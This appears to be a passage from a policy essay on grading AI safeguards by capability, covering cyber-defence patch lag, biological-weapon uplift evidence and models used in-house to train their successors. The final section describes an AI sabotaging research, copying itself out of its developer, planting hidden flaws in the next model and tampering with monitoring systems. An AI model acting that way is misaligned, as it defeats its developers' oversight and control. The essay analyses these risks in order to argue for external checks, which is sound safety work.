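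The argument for grading works well here if the restriction is short. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lets them repair flaws before open-weight models can find them. Withholding it from defenders for years would leave them worse equipped than attackers. But a repair protects nobody until people install it. If a hospital takes a year to update its equipment and open-weight models catch up in six months, the hospital is exposed for six months, however quickly the software company wrote the repair. Helping hospitals update a month sooner would protect them as much as delaying comparable open-weight models by a month, and would also protect them against human hackers.

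### A model that helps with pathogens

A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus should have stricter safeguards, because an epidemic might kill millions before a vaccine was ready. The restrictions would also affect fewer people, since most biologists never need the most dangerous details.

The weak point of grading safeguards by capability is measurement. AISI found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols, working out why experiments fail and answering open-ended questions, where they exceed the expert baseline by up to 60 per cent. However, a randomised trial with mid-2025 models found no significant advantage for novices doing practical work. A government deciding on safeguards therefore has strong evidence of models' knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what people can do with them.

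Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about weapons is already online and the hard part is getting materials, equipment and practical skill. They would focus on screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which protect against attackers whether or not they use AI. Their argument is good for materials and equipment but weaker for skill, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed provides some of the help that a textbook can't.

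Toner suggests defences such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and a universal flu vaccine. A stockpile might take months to build, but a new kind of vaccine could take many years, far longer than the adaptation buffer is likely to last. Each extra month of restriction is therefore more valuable than in the software case, which favours leaving the most dangerous material out of open-weight models from the start.

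### A model that does research inside its developer

In the last case, a company uses an unreleased model to design and train its successor. Customers can't misuse the model, but it could still sabotage the work, copy itself outside the company, or pass a hidden flaw to the next model. The developer might also move too fast to study each new model properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a dangerous system should fail early. A hospital might adopt a diagnostic tool this way. But a developer in a race has reasons to use its newest model immediately to develop the next one, and OpenAI's agents caused damage in what was supposed to be the safe, early stage. Email filters and DNA screening would do little here, although the security of other people's computers would still matter if the model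 escaped.

Adaptation also offers less protection. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long dealt with dangerous tools in bad hands but have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Her point about the frontier is more encouraging, because the danger would come from the newest models, which only a few companies with very large computing clusters can train. A rule could therefore cover most of the relevant developers for as long as only they can, and inspectors would have to visit data centres and offices rather than homes. The short lag of open-weight models would also matter less than it does for terrorism.

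Measurement and safeguards are the main difficulties. METR and Anthropic could not say exactly when AI had doubled the speed of research, and no safeguard has a long record against a model that helps write the company's own security software. A rule that begins at release would do nothing about the model's use inside the company before then. A rule that begins with internal use could limit what the model may change, require people to approve each new training run, and keep the model away from the systems that monitor it. These limits would slow the research, so the company would have a reason to loosen them, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check that they are kept.
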